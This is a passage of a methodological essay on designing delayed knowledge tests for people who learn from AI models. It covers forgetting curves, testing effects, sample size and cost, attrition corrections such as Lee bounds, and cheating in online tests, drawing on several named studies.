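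Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun used the advice people wrote to a friend as a measure of their depth of knowledge. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, several of which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In one, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote their advice. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. The Google users wrote longer advice that varied more from person to person.

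Web searchers read different pages, which could by itself make their advice more varied. Melumad and Yun therefore gave another 1,979 people the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People who got the websites still wrote richer advice. In a separate experiment, adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't remove the difference, but only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

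These results are good evidence that people write less, and less originally, after reading a summary, but weaker evidence about what they know. Melumad and Yun paid people the same whatever they wrote, so short advice may reflect lack of interest as much as lack of understanding. Original advice may also be inaccurate, since a tip about tomatoes can be unusual because it is wrong. People also wrote their advice straight after learning, so the results don't show what they remembered weeks later. A delayed version would need a checklist of correct points, prepared in advance, and markers who don't know which tool each person used.

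Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so Ash and colleagues used GPT‑4 to rate voters' explanations of how they meant to vote in the second survey. It rated how strong and persuasive each explanation was from 1 to 10, so a voter who argued well from a false belief about the measure could have scored highly. As a check, two people rated 90 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated with GPT‑4's at 0.71 and 0.62 and with each other at 0.77, so GPT‑4 was a somewhat less reliable rater than a second person. GPT‑4's ratings did not differ detectably between the groups.

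### Stopping people from repeating remembered answers

If a delayed test reuses questions from an earlier one, people may remember their answers, and taking the first test can itself strengthen their memory. Ash and colleagues drew both quizzes from the same pool of 12 questions per measure. Unless they excluded questions that each voter had already seen, an average of 1.3 of the three questions in the second quiz were repeats.

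One solution is to write two versions of each question, with opposite correct answers. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (Rani, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten false beliefs that were common among women with low literacy in Delhi. For the belief that infertility is always the woman's fault, one question was "Does the fault in childlessness lie only with the woman?" and the other asked whether the problem could lie with the man. A woman who says yes to everything gets one of these right and the other wrong. The women in this study watched a 12-minute AI-generated video rather than talking to an assistant, but the same design would work for a conversation.

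"Yes" was the correct answer to 10 of the 20 questions. The women answered on a five-point scale, which Rani and colleagues scored from −1 (fully accepting the false belief) to +1 (fully rejecting it), with 0 for "don't know".

The women answered five questions before the video. They were tested again straight after it, two weeks later and three weeks later, and each test repeated all the earlier questions and added five new ones. One group of 188 women saw a presenter who looked like someone from their community, and another group of 162 heard the same script from a Western-looking presenter. A control group of 84 answered the first session's questions without seeing a video.

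Scores on the original five questions rose during the first session by 0.12 with the community presenter and by 0.06 with the Western one. Without the new questions, the study would have reported only this improvement. The new questions were easier, and the control group scored 0.19 higher on them than on the original five. Women who saw a video scored only 0.15 or 0.16 higher on the new questions than they had on the original five before watching it. This comparison shows no sign that the correction carried over to the new questions, although it can't rule out a gain of up to about 0.07.

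Three weeks after the video, scores on repeated questions were still 0.14 above the starting point with the community presenter and 0.07 above it with the Western one. By then the women had answered the original questions four times. The control group never came back, so nobody can tell how much of the lasting gain came from the video and how much from repetition. The community presenter's advantage was 0.10 straight after the video, −0.05 at two weeks and 0.13 at three. Knowledge is unlikely to vanish and return within a week, so much of this variation is probably noise. The women's scores in different sessions also correlated at only 0.24.

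The two versions of a question also need to be equally hard. In the Delhi study, the two questions about sanitary pads were almost identical, but the two about vaccines tested different facts. One was whether some vaccinated girls later can't have children, and the other was whether vaccination in pregnancy protects mother and baby. All the women also got the questions in the same order, so if the later ones were harder, lower scores could look like forgetting. It is better to try out both versions beforehand and give each one first to a random half of the participants.

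Reworded questions test whether people know the fact itself. A transfer item tests whether they can use what they learned on new material, as the four-week news study did with items that people hadn't discussed with the AI. Our voter could read about a different referendum, on a plastic bag ban the legislature has already passed, and say how someone who wants to keep the bags should vote. The answer is no, which he can work out only if he understands what yes and no mean in such a vote.

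### When nobody knows the topic in advance

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the topic and could write their questions beforehand. Ordinary users ask about whatever they like, so researchers have to write the questions after seeing what the users asked. The obvious method, listing what the assistant said in the transcript and asking about that, makes the assistant look better than it is.

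Suppose the official guide makes ten points about the rent law. One voter asks the assistant, which covers six of them and gets one of the six wrong. Another voter searches the web and learns seven, four of which the assistant got right and three of which it left out. Both voters remember everything they read and know nothing else about the law.

| Questions and answer key | Assistant user | Web searcher |
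|---|---|---|
| The assistant's six points, marked by what it said | 100% | 67% |
| The assistant's six points, marked by the official guide | 83% | 67% |
| All ten points, marked by the official guide | 50% | 70% |

If the answer key comes from the transcript, the user gets a point for believing the assistant's mistake. Checking the key against the guide corrects that, but the test still leaves out everything the assistant failed to mention. Only a test that covers the full list shows that the web searcher knows more.

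The questions should therefore be based on what the user wanted to know and on a source other than the assistant. The BallotBot study is a useful model. Ash and colleagues asked voters for one to three questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote, then assigned them to the guide or the chatbot. The voters later looked for the answers using their assigned source. BallotBot users spent 80 per cent longer looking, and about three-quarters of each group reported finding an answer, but nobody checked whether the answers were right.

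A delayed test could add that check. The researcher would collect each user's question and randomly assign the user to the assistant or the comparison condition. Someone who has seen neither the transcript nor the search history would write the test from reliable sources. People who asked similar questions would get the same items in both conditions. Otherwise, scores might differ only because one group asked about easier subjects.

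A language model can draft the items quickly, but if the user talked to that same model, it may repeat a mistake from the conversation in the answer key. Two people who know the subject should work out the answers independently, without knowing which condition the users for each item were in, and the researcher should drop or rewrite any item on which they disagree. It also helps to try the items on a few people who have just read the source and a few who haven't. If both groups do equally well on an item, it doesn't measure what the source teaches.

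Once the test is written, the researcher can use the transcript to mark each item as something the assistant explained correctly, got wrong or left out. A low delayed score on the items it explained correctly suggests that people forgot, while wrong answers on the items it got wrong may mean that they remembered its mistake.

The test shouldn't score questions of opinion, such as whether the rent law is good for the city. Where experts disagree about a fact, such as the law's effect on new building, an item can ask what each side claims, or offer "the evidence doesn't settle this" as the correct answer. But attributing a claim to someone changes what makes the statement true. One statement that Luettgau and colleagues classed as false was that some scientists had claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates. That statement is true if even a few scientists made the claim, whatever effect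 lockdowns had.

Other answers change between the conversation and the test. Luettgau and colleagues also used the statement that experts widely expected migration to the UK to fall in 2024, which made sense only for a short time. BallotBot's pool included a question about California's current minimum wage, with $16 an hour as the correct answer. The wage rose to $16.50 on 1 January 2025, and because $16.50 was not among the options, a voter who took the test that month could not have answered correctly. Putting a date in the question avoids this, as in "What was California's minimum wage in October 2024?" When the user needs to know the current figure, the researcher should check the key again on the day of the test and report separately on the people who gave the old answer, since they may have learned exactly what the assistant told them.

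## Choosing how long to wait

Our voter has an obvious retention interval, because he needs to understand the rent law on the day he fills in his ballot. Most conversations with an assistant have no such date. Someone who asks how pension fees work may need the answer next week, in ten years or never. The researcher then has to pick a delay, and which of two assistants scores higher can depend on that choice.

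### The forgetting curve

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how memory declines with time in 1879 and 1880, using himself as the only subject. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them, then learned the same rows again after a delay of between 20 minutes and 31 days. His measure, savings, is the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

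The formula also works with the number of readings instead of time. Someone who needs 25 readings to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later has savings of 5/25, or 20 per cent. Savings can reveal memories that a quiz misses. For example, a voter who can't say which buildings the law covers may still relearn them faster than someone who never knew.

*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros as the subject, who spent about 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

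| Delay | Ebbinghaus's savings | Dros's savings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both men lost more in the first hour than in the following month. Dros's last figure is probably too low, because he learned all the lists for that delay early, when he was learning faster. Correcting for this raises it to 14 per cent. The two subjects of an earlier German replication saved 20 and 26 per cent after 31 days. Dros did slightly better after a day than after nine hours. Murre and Dros suspect that sleep helped, though their experiment can't show it.

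Two formulas are common for such curves. In the exponential form, memory loses the same proportion every day, so it has a half-life, *h*, like a radioactive substance:

score at time t = first score × ½^(t/h)

In the power form, memory loses the same proportion each time the delay doubles, so forgetting keeps slowing down:

score at time t = a × t^(−b)

Forgetting slowed over time in Ebbinghaus's results, so no single half-life fits them. Between his first two tests, savings fell at a rate that would halve them in less than two hours, but between day 1 and day 31 the rate was so slow that halving would have taken about 44 days. The power curve that Murre and Dros fitted to his data is roughly 0.32 × t^(−0.13), with t in days. On this curve, each doubling of the delay reduces savings by about 9 per cent, and the predicted savings after 31 days are 20 per cent, close to the 21 per cent he measured.

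The choice of formula matters most when a researcher tests people early and extrapolates. Say a group of voters gets 80 per cent of the answers right after the conversation and 60 per cent a week later. If forgetting is exponential, the half-life is

h = 7 × ln 2 / ln(80/60) ≈ 17 days,

and the voters will get about 25 per cent right after four weeks. A power curve through the same two scores, 80 × (1 + t)^(−0.14), predicts 50 per cent. (Adding 1 to t stops the formula from giving an infinite score at the start.)

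Psychologists have not settled on a formula for how memory fades over time. *On the Form of Forgetting* (Wixted and Ebbesen, 1991) reported three experiments, with people and pigeons, in which a power curve fit the results better than five alternatives. But *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024) compared five formulas on 916 data sets, and the power curve was the best fit least often. A logarithmic curve was the best fit most often, closely followed by a straight line, which did best with long delays and, less consistently, with complex material such as stories. In some data sets, scores did not fall at all. A conversation about a rent law is more like a story than a list of syllables, so the steep early drop that Ebbinghaus found may not apply to it. It is safest to test people at the delay of interest.

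### When the better method changes

Testing too early can also make the less effective method look better, as it would have in the earlier comparison of rereading and self-testing. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The students reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down what they remembered of the other, without seeing it again. A third took the final test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week.

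| Final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after self-testing | Advantage of self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% | −6 points |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% | +14 points |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% | +14 points |

The order had reversed after two days, and the gap was no wider after a week. If one version of an assistant explains the rent law twice and another explains it once and then asks the voter to put it in his own words, the first version could lead to higher quiz scores at the end of the chat but lower scores by the time he votes. The sea otter results don't show whether or when the order would reverse for the two assistants.

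The best time to return to a topic also depends on when people will need it. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts. They reviewed the facts after a gap of a few minutes to 105 days, then took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after the review. For each test delay, the table gives the estimated best gap for recall and how much the best gap tested raised scores compared with reviewing straight away.

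| Time from review to test | Best gap before the review | Relative gain in recall | Relative gain in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 10% | 1% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 59% | 10% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 111% | 31% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 77% | 60% |

If Cepeda and colleagues had used only a multiple-choice test after one week, they would have found almost no benefit from spacing, presumably because most people could still recognise the answers. On recall tests ten weeks after the review, the best gap between study and review more than doubled scores. These figures come only from people who finished, and more dropped out at the longer delays. Still, anyone designing an assistant to bring a topic up again, or to schedule reviews from data on forgetting, first has to decide how long the knowledge should last.

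### From one day to three months

For a conversation without a natural deadline, the researcher can start from what each delay would reveal.

| Retention interval | What a difference between the groups would show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One day | The advantage survived the end of the chat and a night's sleep | The order of two methods may still change |
| One week | The advantage survived a delay long enough to reverse the order of rereading and self-testing | Misses most of the benefit of methods that pay off slowly, such as spacing |
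| One month | People know more when they make a decision some weeks away, such as a vote | Many have met the topic elsewhere |
| Three months | The conversation left lasting knowledge | A result of no difference could have many causes, and some answers will have changed |

Studies of students using ChatGPT have waited 48 hours or a week, which suits an exam better than a vote.

Information from other sources can shrink the gap between the groups even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 60 per cent of assistant users and 40 per cent of web searchers know what a yes vote does when they finish. Each week after that, one in ten of the people who still don't know find out from an advertisement, a neighbour or the official guide. The gap shrinks by a tenth each week, from 20 points to 13 after four weeks and 5 after thirteen. Measuring a 5-point gap with the same relative precision as a 20-point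 gap takes about 15 times as many people.

That shrinkage reflects a real change, because by then the conversation makes less difference to what voters know. But news also adds noise, since some people follow the campaign closely and others ignore it. Testing both groups in the same week at least means the same news is available to both. Researchers can usefully ask people what else they read, but they shouldn't exclude those who looked the topic up. The conversation may have made those people curious, so leaving them out would undo the random assignment.

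Testing people after two delays is better than testing them after one, because a single score can't show whether a small advantage was always small or has shrunk. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested people immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30. Earlier work had found no significant loss after one week, and some researchers thought a loss might appear by two. In their first experiment, people read a message that prepared them for misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message's effect was 0.74 SD immediately, 0.38 SD after 8 days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. Most of the loss came in the first eight days, which the first and last figures alone would not have shown.

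Forgetting can also speed up over time. In *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025), Kornell and Bjork tested 99 people on pairs of unrelated words that they had already recalled once. They still recalled 96 per cent of the pairs after 2 other items and 91 per cent after 20, but only 66 per cent after 80. Kornell and Bjork's explanation is that a person can recall a fact only while its strength in memory is above a threshold. If most facts start well above it, they can all weaken for some time before the score drops much. The delays were very short, and the result may not carry over to weeks, but a good score after one week doesn't guarantee a good one after four.

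For most conversations, it is reasonable to test users after one week and again after one month. If they must make a decision by a known date, as with the vote, the later test should come just before that date.

### An early test is also practice

Giving everyone the same quiz several times can raise the later scores, because the first quiz makes people recall what they have just learned, which is what helped the students who tested themselves. In a second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke had 180 students read a passage four times, read it three times and recall it once, or read it once and recall it three times. A week later, they remembered 40, 56 and 61 per cent of it, respectively. Replacing one reading with one test added 16 percentage points, even though nobody told the students which answers were right. The students who only read had been the most confident that they would remember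 the passage.

The testing effect, in which being tested on something helps people remember it, can last for weeks. In Butler and Roediger's *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, people who took a test soon after a lecture scored higher a month later.

Even if both groups take the early quiz, its benefit to memory often won't cancel out, because a quiz without feedback mainly strengthens what people manage to recall, and the better-informed group recalls more. Suppose assistant users know 80 per cent of the answers straight after the conversation and the comparison group knows 40 per cent. Suppose also that after a month people retain half of what they knew if they took no early quiz, and three-quarters if they did. The gap between the groups would then be 20 percentage points without the early quiz and 30 with it.

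| Score after a month | With an early quiz | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant users | 60% | 40% |
| Comparison group | 30% | 20% |
| Difference | 30 points | 20 points |

The early quiz has added 10 points to the assistant's apparent advantage. Ordinary users don't take a quiz when they close the chat window, so 20 points is the better estimate of the assistant's effect on them. Revealing the correct answers after the quiz would cause a different problem, because the comparison group would learn them too.

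Some evidence suggests that testing people helps them retain what they learned even outside studies of word lists and textbook passages. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) reports experiments with Bad News, a game that teaches players the tricks behind fake news. When the researchers tested 151 people regularly, the game's effect stayed stable for at least three months. In a second experiment, with 194 people and no regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. The experiments were separate and their samples modest, so chance may explain part of the difference, but regular quizzes could make a temporary effect look lasting.

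The simplest remedy is to ask each question only once. The researcher splits the questions at random for each person, asks half immediately and saves the rest for later. Each test then has fewer questions, so the scores are noisier. The split may not remove the problem completely, since the Association for Psychological Science's *Test Enhanced Learning* cites work by Chan, McDermott and Roediger suggesting that testing can also help people remember related, untested material.

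The other remedy is to give some people no early test. The table above has the structure of the Solomon four-group design, which Richard Solomon proposed in 1949 to find out whether a test before a treatment changes the treatment's effect. The same concern applies to quizzes before the conversation, because a voter who has just answered a question about what "yes" means may well ask the assistant about it. In the version here, the researcher randomly assigns people to the assistant or the comparison condition, and within each to an early test or none. The people without an early test give a delayed result that early testing hasn't affected, and comparing the two columns shows how much the early test changed the result. Measuring that change takes four times as many people as measuring the assistant's average effect with the same precision.

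A researcher who doesn't need to know the size of the testing effect can test different people at each delay, as Maertens and colleagues did in their climate experiment. Each person takes the test only once, so nobody has practised, but the researcher can then measure only how much the groups' averages fell and can't tell which individuals forgot.

### Reporting what lasted

It is tempting to sum up persistence as a percentage:

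share retained = delayed effect / first effect

If the assistant's advantage was 20 points after the conversation and 10 points a month later, people retained half of it. But the first effect is itself an estimate. If its standard error is 3 points, it could easily be 3 points too low or too high. When the first effect is small, dividing by such an uncertain number makes the fraction retained very uncertain too.

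| True effects | Share if the first comes out 3 points low | Correct share | Share if it comes out 3 points high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, then 10 | 59% | 50% | 43% |
| 4 points, then 2 | 200% | 50% | 29% |

In the second row, the same ordinary error could make an effect that halved appear to have doubled. The table leaves out errors in the delayed effect, which make the comparison even less reliable.

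Maertens and colleagues reported such shares for a short video that taught people to spot emotional manipulation. Its effect was 0.295 SD at first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.229 to 0.361) and 0.230 SD after 29 days (0.093 to 0.367), so people retained 78 per cent of it. Groups that also watched the same video again or a warning about misinformation retained about 86 per cent. The difference means very little, because a rough calculation that treats the initial and delayed estimates as independent puts the 78 per cent figure anywhere between 31 and 133 per cent. A group that watched a video designed to refresh their memory had an effect of 0.440 SD, about one and a half times the original, which Maertens and colleagues described as 100 per cent retention.

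It is better to report the effects at both times and the change between them, with a confidence interval for the change, as in the reanalysis of the psychology-myths experiment. For the original video, the effect fell by 0.07 SD, with a rough interval from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.09, so it is unclear from the study whether the effect faded.

A lower delayed score doesn't by itself show faster forgetting, because people may have learned less to begin with. Even with both an immediate and a delayed score, the conclusion can depend on how forgetting is calculated.

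| Group | Straight after | A month later | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20 | 50% |

Group B ended far below group A, but it lost fewer points and the same share of its starting score. Group C lost as many points as A but twice the share. *Measuring forgetting* reviews a 1980s dispute over whether a group like C forgot faster. Slamecka and McElree gave people either one or three chances to study lists and tested them up to five days later. Extra study raised the first score but had little effect on how fast scores then fell, so they concluded that groups need not start at the same level for their forgetting to be compared.

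In *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (1985), Loftus objected to comparing groups by how much they forget over the same period. A large lump of radioactive material loses more atoms per day than a small one, although both have the same half-life. He proposed comparing how long each group takes to fall from one given score to another. This requires testing at several delays, and the groups' ranges of scores must overlap. With only two tests, a researcher can report the scores but should be wary of saying which group forgot faster.

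The results seem easier to interpret when the curves cross. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only read started highest, at 83 per cent after five minutes, and ended lowest, so they forgot more by either measure. But Kornell and Bjork's threshold could also explain this. Self-testing raises the facts people recall well above the threshold, so even if those facts fade at the normal rate, they stay recallable for longer. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to the voter, because either way he can recall more on the day he votes.

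## Recruiting enough people, getting them back and trusting their answers

A delayed test usually has to detect a smaller difference than an immediate one, and with fewer people, because some never come back. In the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.74 to 0.28 standard deviations in four weeks. Detecting the smaller effect takes about seven times as many people. Those who return may have looked up the answers, and a few may be bots.

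### How many people

Researchers often plan for 80 per cent power, which means that if the difference they are looking for exists, they have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The derivation in Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* starts from the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people each:

standard error = SD × √(2/n)

An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates also vary by chance, and one in five falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference. For four estimates in five to reach significance, the true difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Rearranging gives

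n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the true difference in SDs. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested memorising the formula with 16 on top.

If a conversation leaves voters 0.2 SD better informed than a web search does, a study needs about 390 people per group at the delayed test to detect the difference. If only 70 per cent return, it has to recruit 560 per group. Two versions of the same assistant will often give nearly the same answer, so the difference in how well informed their users are could well be 0.05 SD. Detecting that takes about 6,300 people per group.

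Small studies can mislead even when they find a significant effect. With 50 people per group, an estimate has to reach 0.39 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, any significant result in the right direction will be about twice that size or larger.

Testing people before the conversation reduces the number of participants a study needs, because much of the spread in delayed scores comes from what people already knew. If baseline and delayed scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the baseline score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r² (Borm, 2007). A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the sample by about a third. Noisy scores lower the correlation and make the reduction smaller. In the Delhi study of health beliefs, where scores in different sessions correlated at 0.24, it would have been less than 6 per cent.

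Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour. Academic researchers pay Prolific a fee of a third on top, according to its *What is your pricing?*, which brings the total to $16 an hour. The table assumes a 20-minute first session, a 10-minute delayed test and a return rate of 70 per cent. The last column also assumes a five-minute baseline test that correlates at 0.6 with the delayed test.

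| Difference to detect | Needed at the delayed test, per group | Recruits per group | Cost of both groups | Cost with a baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 392 | 560 | $8,100 | $6,100 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,568 | 2,240 | $32,300 | $24,500 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 8,960 | $129,000 | $97,900 |

The baseline test cuts the cost by 24 per cent rather than 36, because everyone has to be paid for taking it. A company would pay about 7 per cent more, because Prolific charges companies a higher fee. Neither total includes the cost of writing and checking the questions.

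### When people don't come back

Attrition is the loss of participants between the conversation and the delayed test. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost precision, but does not reduce the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each group.

Suppose the conversation taught nobody anything, and that in each group half the voters follow politics and would get 80 per cent on the delayed test, while the other half would get 40 per cent. A fair comparison would then show no difference between the groups.

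| | Politics followers who return | Others who return | Overall return rate | Average score of those who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High but equal attrition** | | | | |
| Assistant group | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Comparison group | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| **Lower but unequal attrition** | | | | |
| Assistant group | 90% | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| Comparison group | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |

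In the first case, 40 per cent of the voters drop out and both averages are too high, but the difference between them is still zero. In the second case, only 20 per cent drop out, yet the assistant appears to have raised scores by 6 points. Dropout rates in the psychology-myths experiment were also unequal, though less so.

Two groups with equal return rates may still not be comparable, because one may lose its busy members and the other its bored ones. The World Bank's *Lee Bounds in Practice* gives the example of a trial with response rates of 32 and 31 per cent. The rates are nearly equal, but more than two-thirds of the participants are missing, and a reader would still want to know whether those who stayed resemble those who left, and whether those who stayed are similar across the two groups.

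Researchers sometimes add to the problem by excluding people who barely used the assistant. Those people are probably less interested in the topic, and their counterparts in the comparison group stay in. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the assistant as intended, but researchers still need everyone's delayed scores.

### Who came back to Althea

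Attrition matters a great deal in *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a study with a delayed follow-up. Althea is an AI system that helps people check claims, such as one that the Obamas had sold a house to a former client of Jeffrey Epstein. The team recruited 961 American adults, who judged whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. One group explored the evidence step by step with Althea, and another read Althea's verdict and its sources. A third group checked the claims with whatever websites or tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news.

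About ten days later, 601 people returned and judged claims without Althea. They all judged five new claims, and everyone except the self-searchers also rejudged five from the first session. The first-session scores below are for the people who returned.

| Group | Started | Returned | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored with Althea | 203 | 74.5% | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
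| Read Althea's verdict | 218 | 70.6% | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Searched for themselves | 321 | 45.8% | 75.8% | not asked | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 219 | 67.3% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

On the claims they had already seen, Althea's users began about 26 points ahead of the news readers and ended 8 or 9 points ahead. The news readers, who had learned nothing about these claims, also got worse at judging them, perhaps because a false claim seems truer the second time people see it. On new claims, Althea's users did no better than the news readers, while the self-searchers were 16 to 18 points ahead of everyone else.

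Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves accuracy now is least likely to teach people to check claims on their own. The finding that Althea's users gained nothing detectable on new claims comes from three groups that the team randomised together and that returned at similar rates. The self-searchers' lead is much less secure. The team recruited them later, in a separate phase, so people were not randomly assigned to search or use Althea, and more than half of the self-searchers did not return. They also seemed to keep their accuracy over the ten days, but that result compares five new claims with different ones from the first session. The news readers found the new claims easier than the repeated ones, so the self-searchers may have too.

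### Allowing for the missing people

The economist David Lee proposed a way to measure how much damage unequal attrition could have done in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009). He was studying a job-training programme whose effect on wages was visible only among people who had found work. His method assumes that being in one group can make people more likely to return but never less. Everyone who came back from the group with the lower return rate would then have come back from the other group as well, and the other group contains some extra people on top. Their share of that group's returners is

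share to trim = (higher return rate − lower return rate) / higher return rate.

If a larger share of one group returns for the follow-up, nobody knows which of its members are the extra people. The researcher therefore calculates the difference between the groups' average scores twice, first without the lowest scores in the group with the higher return rate and then without the highest. Each time, the researcher removes just enough scores to make the return rates equal. The two results are called Lee bounds, and they apply only to people who would have returned whichever group they were assigned to.

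For the comparison between people who explored with Althea and people who read the news, the share to trim is (74.5 − 67.3) / 74.5, or about 10 per cent. Judging by the published significance tests, individual scores on the new claims had an SD of roughly 32 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, the news readers' 3-point advantage becomes, after trimming, a range from 9 points in their favour to 3 in Althea's. With the same spread on the repeated claims, Althea's 9-point advantage becomes a range from 3 to 15. Sampling error widens both ranges, but unequal attrition probably doesn't account for the lasting benefit on claims that people had checked with Althea.

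The share for the comparison between the explorers and the self-searchers is (74.5 − 45.8) / 74.5, or 39 per cent. The same rough calculation gives a range for the self-searchers' 18-point lead of slightly below zero to about 38 points, so in the worst case attrition could account for all of it.

Churina and colleagues also ran a trimming test. They removed the best scorers from the self-search group, which still scored higher, with 63.0 per cent against the explorers' 58.7. But the self-search group had already lost the most people, and Lee's method trims the group that returned in larger numbers, which here would mean removing the weakest explorers.

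Lee bounds use only the return rates and the scores. Inverse-probability weighting also uses what the researcher knows about the people who left. She estimates each person's chance of returning, p, from characteristics such as age, education and first score, then counts each person who returns 1/p times. If 80 of 100 graduates return and average 70 per cent, while 40 of 100 non-graduates return and average 50 per cent, the plain average is 63 per cent. Counting each returning graduate 1.25 times and each returning non-graduate 2.5 times restores the original mix and gives an average of 60 per cent.

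Weighting works if people who left would have scored like those who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics, and if everyone had some chance of returning. Self-searchers who came back to the Althea study had slightly more education and income than those who didn't. Weighting could correct for those differences, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how much people enjoyed the task.

A researcher can use a sensitivity shift to check how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. She supposes that the missing people would have scored a certain number of points lower than similar people who returned, and increases that number until the conclusion no longer holds. The method can't determine the true number, so somebody still has to judge what is plausible. Churina and colleagues calculated that the missing self-searchers would have had to average between 43 and 48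 per cent on the new claims to eliminate the group's lead. That is 29 to 34 points below the self-searchers who returned, although the two sets had been only 5 points apart in the first session.

The calculation assumes that people missing from the other groups would have scored the same as those who returned. If dropouts would instead have scored lower by the same amount in every group, that amount would have to be about 64 points to cancel the lead over the explorers. Attrition therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole lead, even though the Lee bounds don't rule it out. None of these methods corrects for recruiting the self-searchers separately.

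A researcher can also plan for attrition by partly randomising who responds, as DiNardo, McCrary and Sanbonmatsu (2006) discuss. For instance, the researcher could offer a random half of each group a larger payment for returning. If the larger payment brings more people back and the difference between the groups stays the same, the harder-to-reach people probably don't change the answer. Prolific's fee applies to bonuses too, so an extra $3 costs an academic $4.

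### Looking up the answers

The self-searchers judged 76 per cent of claims correctly when they could use any website, and 77 per cent of a different set when they were meant to work without tools. They may have become good at spotting false claims, or some may have searched again, as they had been told to do in the first session. Churina and colleagues did not log which sources this group consulted, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

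People often look up answers in online tests. In the 2016 American National Election Study, 23 per cent of people interviewed face to face knew that senators serve six years, compared with 45 per cent of those who answered online. DeBell, in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, cautions that the two groups may have contained different kinds of people. Munzert, Guess and Yang got more direct evidence by tracking people's web browsing in Germany and the United States. Depending on the question, between 0 and 12 per cent looked up the answer, and 23 per cent looked something up at least once during the surveys.

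If the same share of each group looks up every answer, the difference between the groups shrinks by that share, so a 20-point advantage becomes 18 points when one person in ten cheats. Unequal cheating can create a difference where none exists. If everyone knows half the answers, but 20 per cent of the assistant group and 5 per cent of the web searchers ask an assistant during the test and get everything right, the groups will average 60 and 52.5 per cent. The assistant group may well cheat more, because they have just practised asking an assistant.

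DeBell found that participants who cheat often lie about it when asked afterwards, so asking misses many cheaters. A better measure is a catch question, which is so obscure that anyone who answers it correctly almost certainly looked it up. It should require a written answer, since some people will guess right from a list, and the conversation must not have covered it. In an earlier study by DeBell, a quarter of participants answered at least one of two catch questions correctly.

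DeBell found that strongly worded instructions reduced look-ups by about two-thirds. Also asking people to promise not to look anything up, and asking those who still did to stop, brought the share who looked up an answer down to 3 per cent. In Munzert and colleagues' American panel, where people were also asked to promise this, the share was under 1 per cent.

Time limits seem less useful. DeBell reports that most look-ups in one study took 33 to 37 seconds, so a one-minute limit wouldn't prevent them. A shorter limit would penalise slow readers and stress everyone. It is safer to pay people for returning than for correct answers, and to tell them there is no penalty for wrong answers.

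Supervising the test, in person or over video, is probably the most effective check on cheating. When Clifford and Jerit compared online and in-person surveys, 11 per cent of online participants admitted browsing the web during the survey, against 1 per cent of those in person. But supervision is expensive, and some people who would have clicked a link won't turn up for an appointment. One compromise is to supervise a random fifth of each group. If the difference between the groups is much the same with and without supervision, cheating probably isn't causing it, although a sample that small will reveal only large distortions.

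### Help from an AI, and participants who aren't people

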